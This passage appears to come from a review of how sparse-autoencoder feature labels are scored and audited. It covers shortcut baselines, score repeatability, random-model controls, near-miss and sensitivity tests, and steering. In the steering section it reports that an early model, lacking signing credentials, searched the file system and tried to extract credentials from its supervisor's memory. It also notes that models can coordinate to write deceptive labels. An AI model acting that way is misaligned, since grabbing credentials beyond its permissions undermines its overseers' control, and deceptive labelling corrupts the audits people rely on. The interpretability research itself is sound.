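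If the prediction is the same for every token in a passage, η_p is 1, the first term is zero, and the score can't exceed η. For the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288. Someone who knew only the average activation of each passage could therefore score 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

The label "court reports" should get some of this credit if the feature is most active in court reports. But the combined score doesn't show whether the label also identifies the right tokens, so Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part separately.

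### Did the language models use the cues?

The cues are less worrying if the language models ignored them. A model that counted marks should have been less likely to accept an active passage with as many marks as the inactive ones. Chen found no such effect in either of the main scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

The ninth token may have influenced Gemini, which accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when that token had no mark. Those passages may also have been harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on them fell by only 3.6 points, which could be chance.

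Chen also removed the cues by giving each inactive passage the marks of an active passage of the same length. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, and the ninth-token rule's fell from 0.979 to 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0.86 on both versions, with a measured change of −0.001 (interval −0.005 to 0.003), so its score evidently didn't depend on these cues.

Gemini was no longer available for this test. Gemma 3 27B, which Chen used in its place, scored 0.028 higher without the cues.

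The study also doesn't show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. Chen looked for such errors by scoring 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored each feature on the stored passages and on new ones without the position cue, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.732. The ranking from the stored passages had a lower correlation, 0.512, with how well the ninth-token prediction worked for each feature.

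This result doesn't meet the criterion Chen set in advance for showing that the cue distorts rankings, but it doesn't rule out distortion either. When Chen added a position cue to new passages, the scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so it is unclear whether the test would detect a real distortion.

Chen checked one published comparison more directly. The larger of two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, and the smaller one had 0.73. Counting marks works slightly better on the smaller dictionary, so a scorer that used this cue would have understated the gap. The cue therefore can't explain the larger dictionary's higher score.

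### Scores on clean passages

For the new passages, Chen ran GPT-2 Small on web text and cut out 64-token windows at random offsets, so the peak could be anywhere in the window. Most features had five windows containing a token that activated them and five random windows. Predicting activity on the middle token now scored 0.003. Even the best single position, which Chen picked after seeing the results, scored only 0.015.

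The average correlation between Jev's predictions and the true activations was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real label scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. Most of Jev's score came from telling tokens apart within a window, which contributed 0.285. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the Llama in the stored runs, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

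These labels clearly contain information about their features, and a scorer can use it when the passages offer no shortcut. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331, but this drop doesn't measure how much the position cue had helped Jev, because window length also affects scores. When Chen varied the window length and the position of the peak separately, windows of 17 tokens gave scores 0.084 higher than windows of 64 tokens, while centring the peak made almost no difference. An auditor therefore shouldn't compare simulation scores from windows of different lengths.

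### A standard for scores

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it meets two conditions:

- With the real label, the scorer does better than every explanation-free rule on the same test items.
- With a shuffled label, the scorer does no better than the best of those rules.

The researcher has to choose the rules in advance. The stored GPT-2 fuzzing runs fail the first condition, because the language models averaged 0.838 and counting marks gave 0.969. On the clean windows, Jev meets both conditions, because the best rule scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B narrowly misses the second with 0.019, but a difference that small is probably noise, so anyone who applies the standard needs to allow for chance.

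A score can fail the first condition even when the label is good and the scorer used it. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the real labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so it was using the labels. It still fails, because anyone with the file order can score 0.227 without them. The problem is in the test items, and researchers can fix it by rebuilding them. After Chen matched the marks in the fuzzing runs, no rule based on marks could be expected to score above 0.5, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.86. To complete the test, someone would have to run the same items with shuffled labels.

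The standard is also limited by its list of rules. When Chen centred delphi's windows, the rule about the 25th token stopped working, but another rule based on one of the other marks scored 0.994. Chen found that rule only by looking at the results. Giving active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks is safer because it defeats every rule that uses marks alone, including ones nobody has thought of.

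Even a score that meets both conditions depends on the feature as well as the label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests features without using labels. A person or a language model sees several passages, all but one of which activate the feature, and tries to pick out the exception. The results correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.74 for language models and 0.69 for people. A high fuzzing score may therefore largely reflect how clear the feature's pattern is. If the pattern is messy, even the best possible short label may get a low score.

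A feature with a clear pattern may still not matter to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. Labels for these restricted SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Some training seems necessary for a high score, since Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of only 0.55 from an SAE with entirely random weights.

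Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the fuzzing scores were similar to those for trained models, though the gap was larger for the smallest models. Scores were close to chance in a control where each token's input was random noise, redrawn every time the token appeared.

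The features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, and such features are easy to label accurately. A feature labelled "the word 'forged'" could therefore get an excellent score and pass the shuffled-label control in a model that has learned nothing about forgery.

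## Would the same label get the same score again?

A label's score comes from one run of a test, with a particular corpus, explainer and selection of passages. Another researcher could reasonably make different choices and get a different score. To find out how much these choices matter, van der Ben and colleagues scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment.

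Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a score called purity. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the label, and purity is high if the passages that activate the feature most strongly are also the ones that express it. Each experiment changed one thing:

- Corpus: they labelled and scored the features on the Pile, on C4 (another collection of web text), on Wikipedia and on computer code.
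- Draw: they picked ten passages at random from the 100 that most strongly activate a feature, and did this five times, with a new label and score each time.
- Explainer: either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label.
- Wording: they scored a label and three paraphrases of it on the same passages.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

### Measuring agreement

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

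ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

Within-feature variance is how much one feature's score varies from draw to draw. Suppose three features are each scored in two draws. The table gives two possible outcomes for the second draw, with the same three scores in a different order.

| Feature | First draw | Second draw, outcome 1 | Second draw, outcome 2 |
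|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With outcome 1, the variances of the three pairs of scores are 0.02, 0 and 0.02, so the within-feature variance averages 0.0133. The features' average scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.04. Some of that variance is noise because each average covers only two scores, so the standard correction subtracts half the within-feature variance. This leaves a between-feature variance of 0.0333, and the ICC is 0.0333 / (0.0333 + 0.0133) = 0.71.

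With outcome 2, the within-feature variance rises to 0.0533 and the variance of the feature averages falls to 0.01. After the correction, the between-feature variance is −0.0167 and the ICC is −0.45. But the average score is 0.6 in every column, so someone who looked only at the column averages would miss this.

By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. These are the results, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

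| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly affected simulation and detection scores, but choosing different passages made both nearly useless for telling features apart. Detection was the most stable score overall because it also stayed consistent when the explainer changed. Fuzzing did poorly in every experiment, and the researchers advise against using it on its own.

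Feature 2208 of Pythia got nearly the same label in all five draws, and its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Comparing the labels wouldn't have revealed this variation.

### Why the scores moved

Some of the instability probably comes from short tests. Each detection score is based on ten active and ten inactive passages, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05. Within a draw, the standard deviation of the scores across features was only about 0.05 or 0.06. A typical feature therefore differed from the average by about one answer, which is too little for a 20-passage test to rank features reliably.

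Fuzzing had a different problem. Its scores mostly averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, which left little real variation between features for the ICC to measure. Language models did much better at fuzzing in Chen's stored runs, so it may be more repeatable in versions of the test that scorers can do.

The simulation results have an odd pattern. The paper describes average scores as stable across most conditions, which is true of detection and fuzzing, but the average simulation score changed a great deal between draws:

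| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Chance should hardly move an average over this many features, and it shouldn't give two unrelated models the same good and bad draws. Something common to all the features in a draw, such as the order of the test items, may have raised or lowered their scores together. The ICC for draws counts such a shift as variation within features, which would make simulation look worse than it is. But the shift can't explain everything, because an equal shift for all features would leave their ranking unchanged.

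The rankings did change. To compare two runs, the researchers took the top ten features from each and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. They then divided the result by the value expected for two random lists, so a ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. For simulation across draws, the ratio was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. For detection, it was 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus. When only the wording changed, detection reached 42.87 on Pythia, which corresponds to about nine shared features out of ten.

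Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret, since a feature may respond to different things in different kinds of text. On the Pile, Feature 3070 of Pythia got a label about products, services and technical processes, with a simulation score of 0.81. On Wikipedia, it got a label about disclosures and directives, with a score of 0.44. The feature may be specialised for commercial text, which is rare on Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, and specialisation is an unlikely explanation there because both corpora are so general.

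The corpus also determines which features get a score at all. In the Pythia sample, 258 features were active somewhere in the passages from the Pile, but only 215 in those from Wikipedia.

Finally, the researchers estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores, leaving aside differences between individual features. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the type of SAE for 2%. (The main text puts the draw at 59%.) The type of SAE had its largest share, 15%, in detection on Apertus, but the other choices combined still accounted for more. A difference between two types of SAE measured on one corpus and one draw may therefore come from the choice of passages. These percentages are approximate because the experiments didn't cover every combination of choices.

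### Picking features by score

Suppose an auditor has 250 candidate features and examines the ten with the highest detection scores. Scoring all 250 again could easily produce a mostly different ten. The chosen features will also tend to score lower the next time, because some of them made the list by luck. If the average score is 0.62, the ICC is 0.18 and a feature scores 0.75, the best guess for its next score is 0.62 + 0.18 × 0.13 = 0.64.

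Features left off the list are a bigger concern, because an auditor can't tell from the audit whether a different set of passages would have put an important feature on the list.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check in which a researcher repeats the labelling and scoring several times while varying one factor. The default factor is the draw, which takes the fewest resources to vary. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the overlap between top-ranked features is at least twice what chance would produce. In the researchers' own experiments, none of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws. The check is practical to run, since the draw experiment on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.

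They also propose that every paper report at least the following:

- the name and size of the corpus, and the kind of text in it
- the number of active passages and how the researchers selected them
- the number of draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked features

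This list omits the scorer, which the study kept fixed. It also omits how the researchers made the inactive test items, even though a rule based only on that information can outscore a language model. An ICC describes a whole sample of features, but an audit conclusion may depend on only two or three. The auditor should report the score from every draw for those features. A reader who saw all five simulation scores for Feature 2208 would know not to rely on the best one.

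### Repeatable but wrong

A test is reliable if it gives the same answer each time, and valid if that answer is right. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a feature that responds to hiding could score 0.9 for the label "deception" on every draw of test passages if the people hiding things in those passages are always dishonest.

Researchers have no correct description to check a label against, so they test validity indirectly. They run the same scoring procedure in cases where a high score shouldn't mean much and see whether the scores fall.

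Heap and colleagues ran it on language models that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each with three other versions:

- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the original weights
- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input

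One study fitted SAEs to trained and random versions of models of different sizes, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE. On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. These comparisons average over many features, so noise in individual scores matters less.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how many tokens each feature responds to, using entropy:

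H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token i. With base-2 logarithms, a feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Features from the random models generally had low entropy, and it didn't rise in later layers as it did in the trained model. Among the random models' features, those with higher entropy also tended to score lower. Some of the trained model's features had high entropy and high scores, which suggests that they respond to a meaning that many words can express.

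Some researchers thought the result was better evidence about the scoring than about SAEs. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributed the similar scores to features that respond to single tokens. The discussion cites a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

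There is little disagreement here. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more from trained models than from random ones, and that they are criticizing average scores.

The experiment also does not show that the labels were wrong, since "the word 'small'" can be the correct label for a feature in a random model.

### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In a looser version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) with their random starting points. In the last version, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, at random values.

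The label scores come from 200 features sampled from each SAE. GPT-4o mini wrote each label from up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly, then tried to use the label to tell 50 active passages from 50 inactive ones. Each score therefore rests on 100 passages, compared with 20 for each detection score for Pythia and Apertus. With one common type of SAE, the fully trained version averaged 0.90 and the looser decoder version averaged 0.88. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

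The main claim that the random baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong for label scores. A label describes when a feature is active, and in both decoder versions the encoder could still freely learn when to activate each feature. The looser version also isn't very random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Scores dropped when the encoder was random, and Paulo and colleagues' SAE with entirely random weights scored close to guessing.

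Korznikov and colleagues give a reason to take the looser version seriously. In one ordinary SAE, the reconstruction captured 80% of the variation after 5% of training, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end of training, it captured 86%. Ordinary SAEs may therefore also get much of their performance from directions that training has barely changed.

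Steering uses the feature's decoder direction, but a label can score almost as well when that direction has stayed close to a random one. A high score for predicting activity is therefore poor evidence of what steering with the feature will do.

In another test, the researchers took concepts such as sentiment or the language of a text and, for each one, picked the single feature that best separated examples with and without the concept. Its accuracy averaged 0.72 in the fully trained SAE and 0.64 with a random encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance. An auditor who finds a feature that separates honest transcripts from deceptive ones should therefore repeat the search in a random baseline and report both results.

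Korznikov and colleagues could check validity directly only on artificial data, where they had chosen the true features. They created 3,200 directions to serve as these features, combined about 20 at a time, and made some much more common than others. Three of four types of SAE captured about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. The fourth type recovered 43%. If real models are similar, a dictionary is most likely to miss concepts that the model rarely represents, which may include concealment.

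The researchers present this as a criticism of current tests and "not a verdict against SAEs". Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, in 21 of 30 for matching concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing facts in the model's output. The label scores come from a single run, so they have no significance test.

For new types of SAE, the researchers recommend training all three random versions on the same data, evaluating them with the same measures, repeating the training where possible, and reporting the gap for each measure separately. Anyone following this advice would always report an average label score of 0.90 alongside the 0.88 from the looser baseline.

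## What tests could show that a label is wrong?

A label that is much too broad can still score well if the inactive passages are random. Suppose a dictionary contains a feature labelled "deception", and a scorer using that label sorts 90% of passages correctly in such a test. (The feature is invented, and so are its results in the tests below.)

Besides relying on this score, an auditor who uses the label assumes that the feature responds reliably to deception in general, not just to one kind, and that the passages that activate it share a pattern. The auditor may also assume that the feature affects what the model does. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test.

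### Is the label too broad?

The most direct test uses near-miss negatives, passages that resemble the ones that activate a feature but do not activate it. If the label fits such a passage, the label is too broad. In 2024, EleutherAI considered random counterexamples a weak test of this and described taking them from neighbouring features instead. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) looks for inactive sentences that are similar to the active ones, and reports that machine-written labels tend to be too broad and that close negatives are better at proving them wrong.

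Here are some near misses for the invented feature:

| Passage | Does "deception" fit? | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| A treasurer forges invoices to cover missing money | Yes | Active |
| A trader hides losses from the bank | Yes | Active |
| A treasurer adds up the invoices wrongly | No | Inactive |
| A boy falsely tells his mother that his homework is done | Yes | Inactive |
| A chemist visits a rival's laboratory under a false name | Yes | Inactive |

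The feature is inactive on the boy and the chemist, who are both deceiving someone, so "deception" is too broad. "Financial fraud" fits all five results. If the feature had also been active on the treasurer's arithmetic mistake, the auditor would have needed a label such as "wrong financial figures". If it had been active on the boy, the chemist and a surprise party, "keeping something from someone" would have been a better label.

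Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also propose a way to revise labels. Their method searches a tree of successive revisions and writes the label as a list of components. A feature that responds to both forged signatures and fabricated steel parts could then have a label with two components instead of one vague phrase covering both. Labels in this format scored better. An auditor who revises a label several times should test the final version on new near misses, since the revisions may have fitted it only to the old ones.

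It is also worth looking for text that activates the feature although the label doesn't fit. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, did this for features that supposedly represent reasoning. They ranked features by how differently they responded to reasoning and to other text:

d = (mean activation on reasoning − mean activation on other text) / s

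Here, s is the pooled standard deviation, and only the feature's highest value in each text is used. They selected the 100 features with the largest d. Anthropic's contrastive pairs for Mythos Preview served a similar purpose.

The researchers then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature and inserted them into text without reasoning. If a feature detects reasoning, adding "wait" or "let" to an ordinary sentence shouldn't activate it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became active. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response, so these figures are somewhat higher than a single method would have given.

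For the remaining features examined, a language model guessed what each feature detects and wrote counterexamples. One was a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine that had the style of reasoning but contained none. The language model also paraphrased passages of real reasoning until the feature became inactive. No feature passed every test. The standard was strict, since a feature had to stay active under any paraphrase that preserved the reasoning, but a label like "reasoning" or "deception" implies that it would.

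Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may explain why features respond to single words. In their simplified model, reasoning text has one constant cue, such as the word "wait", and a varied part spread over many directions. If the dictionary's directions are all at right angles, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from the strength along each direction and removes anything weaker than that. With λ = 1, a cue of strength 2 is reduced to 1.5. If the varied part also has a total strength of 2 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, its strength along each is only 2/√100 = 0.2, so all of it is removed. Real SAEs are more complicated, and the researchers offer the model to motivate their tests, not as a proof.

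Deception varies at least as much as reasoning does. The invented feature might respond to "secretly" and "covered up" wherever they appear. An auditor could test this by putting both in a bread recipe ("secretly add the yeast to the covered up dough"). If the feature became active, the auditor would have to narrow the label to something like "words such as 'secretly'".

### Does the feature miss cases?

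Even if the feature, now labelled "financial fraud", is inactive on the recipe, it may still miss some passages about financial fraud. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on text similar to its known examples.

To measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers give a language model 15 short passages on which the feature is active and ask for ten new ones like them. If the feature is active on seven of the ten, its sensitivity is 0.7. The prompt leaves out the feature's label. If the model wrote passages to fit a wrong label, the feature might be inactive on them, and researchers couldn't tell from the test whether the label or the feature was at fault. In early trials, adding machine-written labels to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, and some of those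 labels were too general.

Tian and colleagues tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. This is a small share, though the paper describes it as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity. It is still enough to matter when an audit depends on a few features.

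The low results seem to come from the features rather than the language model. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

The true share of unreliable features may be higher, because the researchers tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They excluded features that were rarely active and those that became inactive when they shortened the passages. A feature for deception could easily be excluded for both reasons, since lies are uncommon in web text and recognising one often takes a long context. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

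Sensitivity determines how much an auditor can conclude from an inactive feature. Suppose one document in five describes financial fraud, and the feature is never active on the rest. If the feature is active on 90% of the fraud documents (a sensitivity of 0.9), finding it inactive lowers the chance that a document describes fraud from 20% to about 2%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance falls only to 11%.

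One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature is active instead of a general one in some cases where both apply. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. Training encourages absorption because it can lower the loss. In the earlier three-feature example, the loss was lower with C alone than with A and B together. If A stands for fraud, B for cryptocurrency and C for cryptocurrency fraud, then A will be inactive on text about cryptocurrency fraud.

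The gaps can be arbitrary. Kim and colleagues describe a feature of Gemma 2 9B that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second feature is active only on "state". An expert thought the labels looked accurate when reading them separately, and noticed the problem only when comparing the two features side by side.

Finding the right feature to compare can be difficult. Some methods pair a specific feature with a general one by assuming that the specific feature should be active only when the general one is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this condition often pairs features with unrelated meanings, so someone still has to read the passages. Searching by label is also difficult because one explanation can describe many features, a problem that McCann (2026) calls descriptive collision in *Descriptive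 Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

Suppose the invented feature is active on six of ten new passages about financial fraud. If the other four all involve cryptocurrency and a cryptocurrency feature is active on them, the label has to be narrowed to "financial fraud, except with cryptocurrency". If the four have nothing in common, rewording the label won't help. The auditor can keep "financial fraud" as a description of what activates the feature, but should report the sensitivity of 0.6 and shouldn't treat an inactive feature as evidence that there is no fraud.

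### Is the fault in the feature or in the label?

When a label fails, an auditor needs to know whether a better one exists. The intruder test can help because it doesn't use a label. People are shown several passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and they try to pick out the one that doesn't. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, people found this intruder among five passages 64% of the time on 105 features of a small model, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on about a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The label is probably wrong if it scores badly on a feature where people can find the intruder, but if they can't find it, there may be nothing for a short label to describe.

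Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool for making this diagnosis across a whole dictionary. They used it on all 16,384 features of a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 passages spanning its range of activity and a label from each of three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each label had a detection score, a fuzzing score and a third score that measures whether the label is closer in meaning to active passages than to inactive ones. The third score uses numerical representations of the text instead of a scorer.

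DECODE also measures how far the explainers agree. It splits their labels into phrases and groups the phrases that have similar meanings. With N explainers, the agreement is

S = (1/N) Σ_k w_k (n_k − 1)/(N − 1)

Here n_k is the number of explainers that contributed to group k, and w_k is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each explainer has a weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. Suppose each of three explainers writes one phrase. If all three phrases fall in the same group, S is 1. If two explainers write "financial fraud" and the third writes "court cases", the first group contributes 2 × ½ = 1 and the second contributes 0, so S is 1/3.

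Agreement can come from a shared bias, so Kim and colleagues combine it with scores and human judgement. They also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels, which means the labelling model may be untrustworthy.

People using DECODE put each feature into one of five categories. The table shows what each would mean for the invented feature.

| Category | Problem | Label that would remain |
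|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | None | "Financial fraud" |
| Missed Syntax | The explainers overlooked a pattern in the spelling | "Words containing 'account'", if the passages also include "on account of" |
| Missed Context | The explainers overlooked a shared topic, field or tone | "Court reports of financial fraud" |
| Noisy Activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | None |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | "Part of financial fraud", with a reference to the other feature |

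Three interpretability researchers tried the tool for about two hours each. They made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand, and software trained on those judgements sorted the remaining features. In each session, 45% to 51% of the features were classed as Well-Explained and 43% to 46% as Noisy Activation. If these classifications are right, most of the failures come from the SAE, and better prompts for the explainer would fix few of them. Meng and colleagues found an even larger share of incoherent features in a dictionary for a different model.

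The totals are rough. One author, helped by Claude Opus 4.8, spent about eight hours sorting the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' results with that author's answers using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts all five categories equally and reaches 1 when every answer matches. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the software's extensions of them scored 0.23 to 0.29. The three sessions also produced very different totals for Missed Syntax, at 70, 1,187 and 820 features.

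The main finding doesn't depend entirely on the software, though. The experts, working by hand, chose Noisy Activation 61 times and the two explainer faults only 20 times. However, the tool had picked many of the features they judged for being typical or hard to classify, so the sample wasn't random.

An automatic rule based on DECODE's default thresholds for scores and similarity recognised only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as Well-Explained. In their sessions, the experts recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features, but they also rejected more of the good labels than the rule did. An auditor who picks features by score alone could therefore end up with many that have no coherent meaning.

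The order in which experts read the evidence also made a difference. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the passages and later reversed three judgements. In one case, the expert rejected the label after finding few matches for the phrase "missing", but on closer reading found wording that did fit, such as "citation omitted". The two experts who read the passages before the labels made no such reversals.

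### Does the feature have the effect its label suggests?

The invented feature's label is now "court reports of financial fraud, except with cryptocurrency". This describes the text that activates the feature, but not what the feature does. To find that out, an auditor has to intervene by steering the feature or ablating it (setting it to zero). Paulo and colleagues scored labels by testing how well they predict the effect of an intervention.

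Choosing features by how they respond to text is a poor way to find those with large effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give the example, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, of two features that always have the same value, where only the second affects the output. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not affect the output. Ordinary text cannot reveal this because the two features never differ there.

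Guo and colleagues prove a more general result. Ordinary text shows how a model's output varies only along the directions in which its activations vary. If an intervention moves the activations in another direction, two models could behave identically on all the observed text and still respond to the intervention in opposite ways. A correlation, a difference in averages or a probe can't show which way the output will move. (The proof allows a wide range of possible models, and stronger assumptions about the model could rule some of them out.)

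With access to the model, researchers can estimate the effect directly:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H is the activation, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to it, and F(H) is an output, such as the log-probability of an answer. ∇F(H) is the gradient of that output, and E is the average over prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a similar approximation to rank features at OpenAI.

Guo and colleagues tested dictionaries for four models on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic, and found that a feature's association with an answer could differ greatly from its effect on that answer. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature most strongly associated with the answer hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd by association raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

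When ablating a feature had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token, where many of the features were inactive, and the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. None of the tasks involved deception, but there is no obvious reason why "deception" features would differ.

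Gradient estimates can also be inaccurate for strong steering. When the researchers steered features at five times their highest observed value, most effects differed from the gradient estimate by more than half the estimate's size. Templeton and colleagues used the same multiple to steer Claude 3 Sonnet's secrecy feature.

In a harder case, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. When the model reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the code that handled them, and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

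Anthropic steered this feature and had the model continue the transcript many times. Strengthening the feature made the model search for credentials less often, although the opposite might have been expected. The model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in this case the model didn't consider reading the memory and worked on the task by ordinary means.

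In some other settings, moderately strengthening the features made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden action, which can lead the model to consider it, and something negative about the action, which can lead to a refusal when it is strong enough.

As further support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense. The closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of only 0.13. A direction with that similarity accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² = 0.017), so this is slight evidence about what the feature mostly represents. The dual role is plausible, but the steering results support it better.

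The table compares what different interpretations of the feature would lead one to expect.

| What the feature might represent | Credential searching when strengthened | Credential searching when weakened |
|---|---|---|
| A risky technique the model could use | More | Less |
| A warning about risk | Less, with more refusals | More |
| Both | More or less, depending on the strength | More or less |
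| Low-level system tools, risky or not | More, or less if the model becomes suspicious | Less |
| **What Anthropic observed** | **Less, with more refusals** | **Less, by ordinary means** |

The label "unsafe and risky code" is compatible with any of the top three rows. An auditor who expected more searching would have taken the result as a refutation, although the label could still be right. If the auditor had expected refusals, the same result would have seemed to confirm the label, even though the feature might represent system tools. Steering alone therefore cannot confirm or refute the label. An auditor also needs to know what activates the feature and has to state in advance what the label predicts.

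The result also depends on what researchers measure. If Anthropic had counted only credential searches, strengthening and weakening the feature would have seemed to have the same effect. Counting refusals separately showed that the effects differed. Anthropic also added the feature's direction at every token, although the feature is normally active at only some tokens. Steering an unrelated feature by the same amount would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in general.

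Suppose ablating the invented feature makes words such as "guilty" and "sentenced" less likely when the model continues a court report. The auditor could then add "promotes the vocabulary of criminal trials" to the label. If ablation changes nothing, the label should describe only what activates the feature. Neither result would justify restoring the word "deception". Restoring it would require a different kind of experiment, one that shows the feature responds when a model lies.

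### What can statistics certify?

In this field, a certificate is a mathematical guarantee that some quantity stays below a limit, with a stated probability of being wrong. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, June 2026) proposes a certificate of whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves enough information for the model to keep predicting text well.

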